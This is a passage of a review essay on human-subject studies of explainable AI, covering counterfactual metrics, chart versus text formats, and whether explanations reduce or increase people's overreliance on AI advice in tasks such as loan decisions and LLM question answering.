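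The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Regions have a large advantage when people are asked where the approved range ends. In the house-price task, the range was only indirect evidence about the true price, and the AI's prediction was already on the screen.

### Whether quality scores match people's preferences

Most researchers who propose a new method never test it on people. They compute scores instead, usually including proximity (the distance d) and sparsity (how many inputs change). If people don't care about these properties, a method's scores could keep improving without the method helping anyone.

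*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) began with a pilot in which 20 people imagined being refused a loan and chose between two ways of getting it approved. The researchers used only pairs in which proximity favoured one option and their own weighted version of it, based on how hard they thought each input was to change, favoured the other. Participants chose the option with the better unweighted proximity score 63.81% of the time and the other only 36% of the time, so the researchers' guesses about difficulty matched people's choices less well than using no weights. The unweighted score did better than the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that proximity captures a little of what people prefer. Because of how the pairs were selected, 63.81% isn't a general rate of agreement between proximity and people's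 choices.

One reason is that people disagree about which changes are difficult. When the researchers ranked the five inputs by how willing each participant was to change them, credit score came second for one person and last for another. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government one than asked for a smaller loan.

In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews of about an hour. The researchers used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found it to change each input. In the second, people chose between pairs of options, one nearest by ordinary proximity and the other nearer by their own weights. They chose the personally weighted option 80% of the time. Such weights could easily reverse the advice for the refused applicant. Raising income scored slightly better than cutting debt under the MAD formula, at 0.4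 against 0.5, but an applicant who found income twice as hard to change would do better to cut debt.

People also had limits on how large a change they would accept. The interviewers kept increasing a change that someone had accepted, for example from an income of 5,500 a month to 6,000 and then 6,500, until the person no longer accepted it. One participant said that a rise of more than 20% would require a new job. Rounding the numbers made no difference to what people chose.

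Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings in a model that first discards options beyond a person's limits and then picks the one that would burden the person least. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%), but this is a small sample, and the choices came from the same people whose answers had inspired the model. The choices were also hypothetical, and someone who says they would change employers to get a loan may not do it.

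Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven scores with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals on qualities such as plausibility, sufficient detail and satisfaction. The counterfactuals came from models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether someone had heart disease. Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. The trust score is high when the altered case is much closer to real cases of the new class than to those of any other class.

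The pattern also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings, and the researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease there was no clear relationship. The direction of these results is hard to interpret because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on the questionnaire. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more changes.

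Combining the scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and on average each kind did worse than guessing the mean rating. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, and individual raters agreed little with one another, which makes any score look worse. The result still counts against using a score as a substitute for asking people, since a good substitute should have shown a strong relationship even in a sample this small. Proximity and sparsity may still be useful for other reasons, such as keeping the explanation short.

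### Harder to read, but sometimes more useful

People don't always find counterfactuals easy, although researchers often say they come naturally because everyday reasoning often involves "if only" thoughts. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 participants accept or reject loan applications. One group worked alone, one saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four also saw an explanation: similar past cases, a SHAP bar chart, a rule made with the Anchors method, or three counterfactual versions of the applicant.

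People who saw the counterfactuals rated their explanation as significantly harder to understand than people who saw the bar chart did. They also rated the AI's prediction and confidence as harder to understand than people who saw these without any explanation did. The layout may partly explain this. Each application had eleven attributes, and the counterfactuals appeared as three altered applicants with the changed values highlighted, which takes much more reading than one sentence. But the similar past cases had much the same layout, and their ratings were not significantly lower.

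Difficulty didn't lead to worse decisions. Cau and Spano report in their summary that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the effect (p = 0.015) missed their own threshold of 0.01. In a follow-up analysis, people distinguished more sharply between the AI's right and wrong predictions when they had counterfactuals, and they found the task less demanding when the AI was right. That would be a welcome contrast with the overreliance that He and colleagues found with their loan explanations. But each person saw just eight applications, only three of which the AI got wrong, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

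Trapp and colleagues compared counterfactuals with causal explanations in a study of smart rooms. They showed 17 people six puzzling scenes and had them rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. In one scene, the lights were dimmer than expected. The causal explanation was that the brightness was at 70% because only one person was in the room. The counterfactual was that the brightness would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector.

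Neither type was better overall. On a five-point scale, participants rated the language of the causal explanations much higher than that of the counterfactual ones (4.24 against 2.94), but rated their content about equally (3.53 and 3.65). They tended to prefer counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the room was doing and the explanation included something they could do about it. When nobody could change the relevant conditions, the two types gave practically the same information. For example, "the meeting room would be unlocked if the time were later than 8:30" is a clumsier way to say that the room stays locked until 8:30.

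Under time pressure, people preferred the causal version. The researchers suggest that sentences with "because" may take less effort to process. But causal explanations did especially well in the first two scenes, when participants had seen little of the counterfactual wording, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the preference. The participants were also personal contacts of the researchers, and they looked at illustrated slides rather than waiting outside a real locked door.

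## What happens when formats are compared directly

Researchers tend to present each kind of content in its usual format. They show attributions as charts, and show rules and counterfactuals as text. Most comparisons of explanations, including Cau and Spano's, therefore do not separate the effect of content from the effect of format.

Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, gave 66 people three explanations of the same book recommendation. These were a sentence naming three similar books from the participant's reading history, a network diagram linking books that had readers in common and using colours for features such as genre, and a SHAP chart. Participants scored higher on "objective understanding" with the sentence than with the diagram (p = 0.046), yet they ranked the diagram first more often than either alternative.

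The sentence may have scored better on understanding than the diagram because it contained the answer to a test item. It included the words "because it is similar", and one of the three items asked how far participants agreed that the system had picked the book for its similarity to their earlier choices. The diagram also displayed shared readers, which suggests a different reason. A diagram with the same content as the sentence might have done just as well, so the result doesn't establish that people like pictures but understand text better.

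To separate the two causes, researchers have to show every content in every format. Suppose four groups answer questions about the lender's model and get these invented shares right:

| Content | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 60% | 70% |
| Counterfactual | 60% | 50% |

Researchers who used only the usual pairings would compare the attribution chart (60%) with the counterfactual text (50%), and might credit the chart for the difference. With all four groups, they would see that, on average, charts and text do equally well and attributions do better than counterfactuals. They would also see that text helps with attributions but hurts with counterfactuals. Statisticians call this last pattern an interaction, and detecting it requires all four groups.

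### Three contents in two formats

In the doctoral thesis *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) tested three kinds of explanation content in each of two formats. Participants judged either a defendant's risk of reoffending or a person's risk of obesity, with advice from a neural network that sorted people into four ordered classes, such as underweight, healthy, overweight and obese. The network correctly classified 67% of defendants and 78% of people in the obesity data.

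The explanations were feature attributions from LIME, rules from Anchors, and counterfactuals from Delaunay's own method. Each appeared as either a bar chart or a bulleted list. For one person whom the network classed as obese, the rule was "family history of obesity, aged 23 to 26, no physical activity". The first condition alone gave 50% confidence in the prediction, adding the second raised it to 71%, and adding the third raised it to 90%, so the chart had a bar for each step. The counterfactual for the same person listed changes to family history and physical activity that would have changed the prediction to "overweight".

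Each task had seven groups, one for each combination of three contents and two formats, plus a control group that saw no explanation. Delaunay recruited 20 people per group, or 280 across the two tasks. Everyone worked through four cases. They made a prediction, rated their confidence in it, and then saw the network's prediction and any explanation their group received. Next, they ticked the inputs they thought the network had used, and could revise their prediction and confidence. They also rated how well they understood the network.

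The ticks produced two scores:

precision = ticked inputs that the explanation named / all ticked inputs

recall = ticked inputs that the explanation named / all inputs that the explanation named

For example, someone who ticks three inputs, only one of which is among the two in the explanation, has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2. (This precision has nothing to do with the precision of an Anchors rule.)

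Content had a large effect on precision in both tasks (p < 0.001), and format had almost none. In the obesity task, median precision was 0.9 for rules, a little over 0.5 for attributions, and 0.3 for counterfactuals, which was about the same as for the control group. Recall in that task resembled the pattern in the invented table. People ticked more of the named inputs when attributions or rules were shown as text, but for counterfactuals they ticked more with a chart.

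Format had its clearest effect on confidence. In the obesity task, people who saw charts gained more confidence in their predictions than people who read text (p < 0.01), but format had no such effect in the recidivism task. Delaunay suspects that charts raised confidence because they look as if more work went into them. Greater confidence is an improvement only when the prediction is right.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with precision or recall. Some people in the control group answered a question about the good and bad points of "the explanation" as if they had received one. One wrote, "The good is that it was easy to read."

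Some conclusions in Delaunay's thesis go beyond these results. Delaunay recommends rules in text form as the most effective for precision and users' sense of understanding, but format had no significant effect on either. Delaunay also concludes that explanations increased trust in the predictions, although the content of the explanation had no significant effect on any trust measure.

### Whether the scoring favoured rules

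The precision score measures how closely people's ticks match the explanation, which isn't quite the same as understanding the model. Suppose a participant reads, "With one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved the loan," and ticks missed payments, debt and income. Those are the three inputs in the lender's formula, but the participant's precision is 1/3 because the sentence named one of them. Someone who ticks missed payments alone gets a perfect score and knows less about the model.

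The score therefore rewards people for treating an explanation as a complete list of reasons. A rule is fairly close to such a list, since its conditions together almost settle the decision, but a counterfactual isn't meant to be complete. Delaunay acknowledges that people who saw counterfactuals couldn't tell whether other inputs mattered, and suggests that "what if" questions would suit counterfactuals better. The score also depends on how many inputs the explanation lists. In the obesity example, the counterfactual listed two, the rule three and the attribution five, so a person who ignored the explanation and ticked five plausible inputs could score at most 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 respectively. This difference in length might explain much of the poor result for counterfactuals, but not the advantage of rules over attributions, which had the longer list.

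The findings about format are less certain than those about content. Delaunay's tables include 36 tests of format or of its interaction with content. Three were significant at the 5% level, all in the obesity task, and chance alone would produce about two. Two of the three were also significant at the 1% level, so chance probably doesn't explain all three, but the interactions depend on comparing groups of only 20 people. Delaunay suggests that the obesity results differed from the recidivism results because the obesity data had more inputs (15 against 8) and lay people have firmer ideas about what causes obesity.

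Other evidence partly supports the view that content matters more than format. In the loan experiment that tested regions and points in each of three formats, content also had a large effect on tested understanding, while format mainly affected how long people took. But content doesn't always matter this much. In Röber and colleagues' house-price study, the explanation types did not differ significantly.

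### The same information as a picture or as text

Researchers can also hold the content constant and vary only the format. Ain, Chatti and colleagues did this in *Visual or Textual* (2026), with a system that recommends videos and articles to students based on concepts the students have marked as not understood. The explanations were similarity scores between those concepts and key phrases in each item. One version displayed the scores with colour bands, word clouds and bar charts, and the other put them into template sentences. The 54 participants used both versions in random order and rated the system after each.

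Participants trusted the system more with the visual version than with the text version (5.64 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied with it (4.21 against 4.01 on a five-point scale). Their ratings of transparency and of their own control did not differ significantly. When asked directly, 46 of the 54 participants preferred the visual version, often because it was quicker to take in. Eleven found the text more transparent, one of them because it "doesn't feel like it's hiding anything", although both versions contained the same information.

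However, that information was easier to reach in the visual version, which displayed the main similarity scores at once, while the text version kept them behind a button. People may have preferred the visual version partly because it required less clicking. Ain and colleagues also write that it produced more "appropriate trust", but their questionnaire measured only how much people trusted the system, not whether they rejected bad recommendations or understood the good ones.

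The study also examined whether the effect of format depended on participants' traits. The visual version increased trust and satisfaction among conscientious participants but not among those low in conscientiousness, and it did not increase trust among people who rely heavily on intuition. Familiarity with charts and technical expertise made no significant difference, though people used to reading charts might be expected to benefit more from the visual version. The study tested ten traits in 54 people, so these results are a weak basis for matching formats to personalities.

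*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) tested what people understood. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached, that shows how learning one fact changes the likelihood of others. In one version of a network about an invented skin condition, learning that a person had used a certain sunscreen raised the probability that they had the condition by 28 percentage points. Sunscreen use suggested that the person had visited a beach linked to the condition, which added 32 points, while the direct link between sunscreen and the condition subtracted 4.

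The verbal explanation described these two routes in turn, with phrases such as "greatly increases" and "slightly reduces". The visual one coloured each arrow by the size of its effect and animated the routes one after the other. The researchers divided 124 people into four groups, which saw the words, the pictures, both, or only the basic diagram. They paid participants a bonus for each correct answer. The table gives the odds of a correct answer as a multiple of the odds with only the basic diagram.

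| Type of question | Words | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much one fact matters | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How two facts interact | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Which route carries the effect | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

If a person had a 40% chance of answering a top-row question correctly with the basic diagram, these odds would raise it to about 87% with words, 79% with pictures and 90% with both. Every figure in the table is a significant improvement, but the difference between words and pictures was not significant for any type of question. The pictures did well given that the questions were in words, which often let people with the verbal explanation look for a matching phrase. The group that saw only pictures had also scored lower on a test of spatial reasoning, but adjusting for this did not change the conclusions.

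Neither format helped significantly when people had to reason beyond the explanation. In one question, participants were told that the person had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach, and had to judge how this would change the probability of the skin condition. The explanations showed how a beach visit affected that probability, but participants had to work out for themselves that the ice cream made a visit more likely.

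### Cancer risks as charts and text

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, varied both the content and the format of explanations for QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The explanations used either SHAP or Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one input at a time to a healthy baseline and records how much the predicted risk changes. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, saw a SHAP chart and either an occlusion chart or an occlusion text. The researchers omitted a SHAP text because they saw no fair way to put SHAP's calculation into words.

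The two charts differ only in content, while the occlusion chart and the occlusion text differ only in format. Members of the public felt that they understood the text better than the chart, by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.030). The medical students showed no such difference, and format did not significantly affect trust in either group. Rago and colleagues write in their summary that format "rather than content, is often the critical factor". But only one of their four direct comparisons of format was significant. One of the four comparisons of content was also significant, with medical students trusting the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart.

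The researchers also tested whether people knew what the percentages in an explanation meant by asking them to choose among four descriptions. A typical participant had a roughly 24% to 39% chance of choosing correctly, depending on the group and the method, compared with 25% for guessing. Only the medical students shown Occlusion-1 explanations did reliably better than guessing.

One wrong answer was that a percentage is an input's share of the predicted risk. The researchers' example shows why this can't be right for Occlusion-1. The patient's predicted risk is 31.9%, but the percentages for the five inputs that raise it add up to about 111. Several symptoms together produce the high risk, so removing any one of them lowers it sharply, and the method counts their shared effect several times. Someone who doesn't know this will misread the numbers in either format.

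### Adding text to pictures

If text and pictures have different strengths, it makes sense to offer both. In the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues, combining them had the highest odds on all three types of question in the table. The combination was significantly better than pictures alone for judging how much one fact matters (p = 0.007). The researchers also report a significant advantage over words alone for questions about routes, but their statistics table gives p = 0.075.

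*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (2024) reached a similar result with a different task, in which 375 people judged whether statements were credible. Text and audio explanations worked better than graphics alone, as did graphics combined with text, audio or both.

In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues studied an app that recommends exercises to people with chronic pain. Its visual explanation gave an overview of everything the user had entered and highlighted the most influential themes. The text explanation focused on a theme, such as negative emotions, and described how it increases pain and why mindfulness might help. The 262 participants first used the app with one of these explanations, and then with a hybrid of the two.

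Most participants preferred the hybrid, including 84% of those who had started with the picture and 74% of those who had started with the text. Some had taken the picture for a summary of their entries rather than an explanation. But the text contained reasons that the picture lacked, so participants may have preferred the hybrid because it had more content. They also always saw the hybrid second, when they already knew the app.

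The ratings favoured the hybrid less than the preferences did. Ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction did not change significantly. Szymanski and colleagues report that people found the hybrid more useful (p < 0.001), but this is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by personality. On a 100-point scale, usefulness ratings rose by 1.6 points among people who enjoy effortful thinking less than most, and fell by 3.9 among those who enjoy it more.

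These ratings don't measure whether anyone understood the recommendations. This matters because Szymanski and other colleagues found in 2021 that lay users preferred visual explanations but often misread them, and did better with text. The pain study's participants leaned more towards text, which the researchers attribute to the higher stakes in health.

Language models make it easy to add text to existing charts. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding this text raised perceived understanding for all seven chart types, by 0.19 to 0.53 points on the rating scale. The largest gain was for a heatmap over an image, but the experiment had only one image scenario. Perceived trust also rose. However, the narratives that Lukassen and colleagues tested also seemed to reassure readers without helping them judge forecasts, so higher ratings for understanding and trust are, on their own,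 a weak reason to add text.

### Where each format did better

| Study | Content | Format | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaunay | Attributions, rules, counterfactuals | Chart or text, fully crossed | Inputs identified; confidence | Rules best on precision; charts raised confidence on obesity only |
| Delarue and colleagues | Different in each format | Sentence, network diagram, SHAP chart | Agreement with statements about the system; preference | Sentence beat diagram on understanding; diagram preferred |
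| Ain and colleagues | Same similarity scores | Interactive visual or text | Ratings | Visual better on trust and satisfaction |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Nearly identical | Words, pictures, both, neither | Correct answers | All explanations helped; words and pictures about equal |
| Rago and colleagues | SHAP, Occlusion-1 | Charts for both, text for one | Ratings; choice of definition | Text felt clearer than the matching chart to the public only |
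| Szymanski and colleagues | Text included extra reasons | Text or picture, then hybrid | Ratings; preference | Hybrid preferred |

Text did better mainly when people had to find a stated reason. Lay users benefited from it in several studies, but the evidence on expertise is mixed. The medical students found text no clearer than the matching chart. In Delarue's study, the sentence did significantly better than the diagram among people who knew AI well. That group had 23 members and the least experienced group only 11, so the study could easily have missed a similar effect among novices.

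Participants said pictures were faster to read, and pictures also scored higher on trust and satisfaction. They suit someone who wants an overview, such as a student choosing among several videos. A display that only raises confidence could do harm when a loan officer has to decide whether to overrule a refusal. In the one experiment here that tested understanding with nearly identical content in both formats, pictures were not significantly worse than words. The poor results for some charts may therefore be due to their particular design or content.

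Visual formats also differ a good deal from one another. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that waterfall and force plots, unlike ordinary bar charts, show how contributions add up to the prediction, but that this may make them harder to read. A result for one kind of chart may not apply to another, even when both display the same SHAP values.

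Format can also make little difference if people don't read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) presented the same feature attributions as highlighting in a data table, as a bar chart and as a longer text. Participants did well on the task and improved with the AI's suggestions, but they often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly didn't look at them in detail. Nyberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making people play the animations before they could continue, but ordinary users of a loan website probably wouldn't accept that requirement.

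## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Suppose the lender's loan officers start getting an explanation with each of the model's recommendations. The explanations can improve their decisions only if the officers read them, learn something true from them and use that to tell good recommendations from bad ones. When a recommendation is bad, the officer also has to find the right answer. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, arranged 107 experiments in a similar sequence, from the explanation to users' perceptions, their behavior and the results. They concluded that researchers still lack a clear account of how these stages connect.

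An explanation can fail to improve a decision at any step. Some people barely look at explanations, and others misread them, as many of Xuan's participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants understood the simple apartment model better when they could see how it worked, but they did less to correct its worst errors. An officer who rightly doubts a recommendation may still not know what to do instead.

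### Counting appropriate reliance

Take 100 applications, with the lender's model right on 80. An officer follows it in 90 cases, including 15 of its 20 errors.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the model | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Officer rejects its advice | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The officer accepts 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so the overreliance rate is 75%. The officer also rejects 5 of the 80 correct recommendations, or 6.25%, which researchers call underreliance. Reliance is appropriate in the other 80 cases, where the officer accepts 75 correct recommendations and rejects 5 wrong ones. A loan application has only two possible outcomes, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. The officer therefore gets 80 decisions right, as many as the model would alone.

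The officer has some ability to spot errors, because someone who followed 90 recommendations picked at random would accept about 18 of the errors and get only 74 decisions right. But paying this officer to review the model's work doesn't make the lender's decisions more accurate.

Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose a more sceptical officer follows 60% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, and so gets 48 + 8 = 56 decisions right. If an explanation raises both rates to 80%, the total becomes 64 + 4 = 68. The officer is no better at telling good advice from bad, but accuracy rises because the officer follows the model more often and the model is usually right.

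### Explanations that persuade

Explanations may have seemed useful in many early experiments only because they made people agree more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier experiments on how explanations affect people working with an AI. In all eight, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

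Bansal's group therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the influential words in a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

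On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Showing them the AI's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%, better than the AI alone. Adding highlighted phrases gave 88%. Across the three tasks, no kind of explanation did significantly better than showing the confidence, even when a person had picked the highlighted phrases.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes about books obvious and so learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, but a loan officer may have to wait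 years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

The researchers also tried giving evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with these recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to solve the problem themselves.

An explanation may reassure people without containing any information. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues as evidence that people can feel they understand explanations with no useful content. For the loan, such an explanation might be "We refused your application because of the result our model calculated from your data." If an empty explanation like this raises trust as much as a real one, the real one's content can't be the cause. *Towards Human-centered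 Explainable AI* recommends comparing explanations with no explanation and, when the aim is to compare techniques, also with baselines such as random explanations.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead judge whether the AI is competent overall. To counter this, they borrowed a technique from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements at the moment of decision, for example with a diagnostic checklist.

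In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose a similar-tasting replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanations immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The others used one of three forcing designs, which made them decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

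The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove when the AI had got it wrong.

| Choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had never seen its recommendation. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, so they must have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. Forcing made people more sceptical of the AI in general, so it would be more worthwhile where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one.

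The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also doesn't guarantee a good final decision. Participants in He's loan experiment did so, and many abandoned correct decisions once they could explore the AI's reasons. According to several studies that Cau and Spano mention, gains from deciding first may come from people agreeing more with the AI, even when it is wrong, rather than thinking more critically.

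When the system's advice was wrong, people also tended to make better decisions if they trusted and liked the system less. A company that chooses its interface by asking users which one they prefer may therefore choose one that helps them less when the advice is wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11%. Other people's share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient, so the evidence of unequal benefit depends on counting only fully correct answers. Cau and Spano, who did not use forcing, found no significant difference in accuracy between such groups in their loan task.

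### Making errors cheaper to spot

Designers can make an AI's advice easier to check instead of forcing people to think before they accept it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check and accept the answer. The researchers think earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because they mostly used ones that were this hard to check.

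Five studies tested the idea with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its suggestion by highlighting a route to that exit on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

On small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance, since people could easily solve the maze themselves. It did not reliably help on medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The same route written out as "left, up, right" did no better than a suggestion with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

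In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version. A program that can colour the illegal part of a route has already detected the error, so it could withhold the answer instead.

A route through a maze is a good explanation because it proves whether the answer is right, which most explanations in this field don't do. A bar chart of the refused applicant's debt and missed payments shows how the model reached its score, but an officer could check every bar and still not know whether the applicant would repay. The dates of the two missed payments would be more useful because the officer could compare them with the bank's records. That would catch a decision based on wrong data but not one based on a bad model.

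The maze studies show that overreliance is not inevitable and that people respond to effort and reward. They leave open how often designers can make an AI's mistakes this easy to see.

### Sources and contradictions in language model answers

More recent experiments have mostly found the same problem in new kinds of system. Marusich's participants followed a language model's predictions more often when they came with justifications, mainly in cases where the predictions were wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether links to sources help. Its 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with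 an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

An "explanation" here is a set of facts supporting the answer, not an account of how a model produced it.

Each question had only two possible answers, so participants' accuracy follows from how often they accepted the model's right and wrong answers. The last column gives their estimated accuracy with a model that is right 80% of the time, assuming they would accept its answers at the same rates.

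| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy in the experiment | Estimated accuracy with a better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 69% |

Explanations made people accept more of both the correct and the wrong answers. Sources made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. People did best with sources alone in the experiment, but with the better model they would do best with both sources and explanations, because the answers they were persuaded to accept would usually be correct. A designer needs to know how often the model is right to choose between these displays.

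In a study by Kim and colleagues, people accepted a model's wrong answers more often than its correct ones when it gave no explanation or sources. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. People who know more about the subject might rely on a model differently.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they ignored the sources offered. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people click more. Participants who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and generally accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources might do harm, since several participants took the presence of links as a sign of credibility.

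Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. This fits the idea that people catch more errors when they are easy to check, but people still missed or ignored the contradictions most of the time. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

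Kim's group suggests that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. That might help with careless answers, but a false but consistent explanation would pass the check, and people might then trust it more.

### What the reviews add up to

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists which of the 97 papers it covers found a benefit from explanations compared with a group that had none. A paper can be listed as finding both a benefit and no benefit if, for example, one explanation worked and another did not.

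| Outcome | Papers with a positive effect | Papers with no effect, a negative one or a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 9 |
| Self-reported understanding | 8 | 3 |
| Tested understanding | 8 | 7 |
| Performance of people working with the AI | 9 | 3 |

Explanations usually make people feel that they understand, but their effect on tested understanding is much less certain.

The results for performance, which look surprisingly good given the experiments by Bansal and Buçinca, come from counting papers. A count gives small and large studies equal weight and ignores the size of the effect. Papers with positive results may also have been easier to publish. People's performance can improve because they agree more with an accurate AI, as the sceptical loan officer's did. The survey also describes a study in which explanations improved novices' performance and lowered that of experts, so the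 average for a mixed group could hide both effects.

The review by Reinhard's group is newer, with a search that ran to May 2025. The researchers began with 853 search results from 20 journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction, and added papers by following citations. They analysed the 107 experiments qualitatively to build a framework of causes and effects. The framework shows which links researchers have studied, but the review doesn't estimate how much explanations improve decisions on average. The researchers call for work on how explanations affect the way people delegate tasks to AI over the long term, which a single session with online workers can't show.

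These reviews all cover papers that tested explanations on people, but many papers on explainable AI don't. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases that suggested human testing and found 253 papers. Of these, 128 had tested an explanation method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

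The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback". It omitted "user study", one of the most common terms for this research, so it would miss papers whose abstracts used only that phrase. The total also includes papers that never proposed an explanation method. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated their methods with users. Either figure shows a serious shortage of human testing, but "fewer than 1%" is a poor estimate of how many papers include it.

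The quality of the tests is a separate problem. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some tests could make almost any method look successful. In some, researchers only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no. In others, they compared their method with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

### Evidence for and against each option

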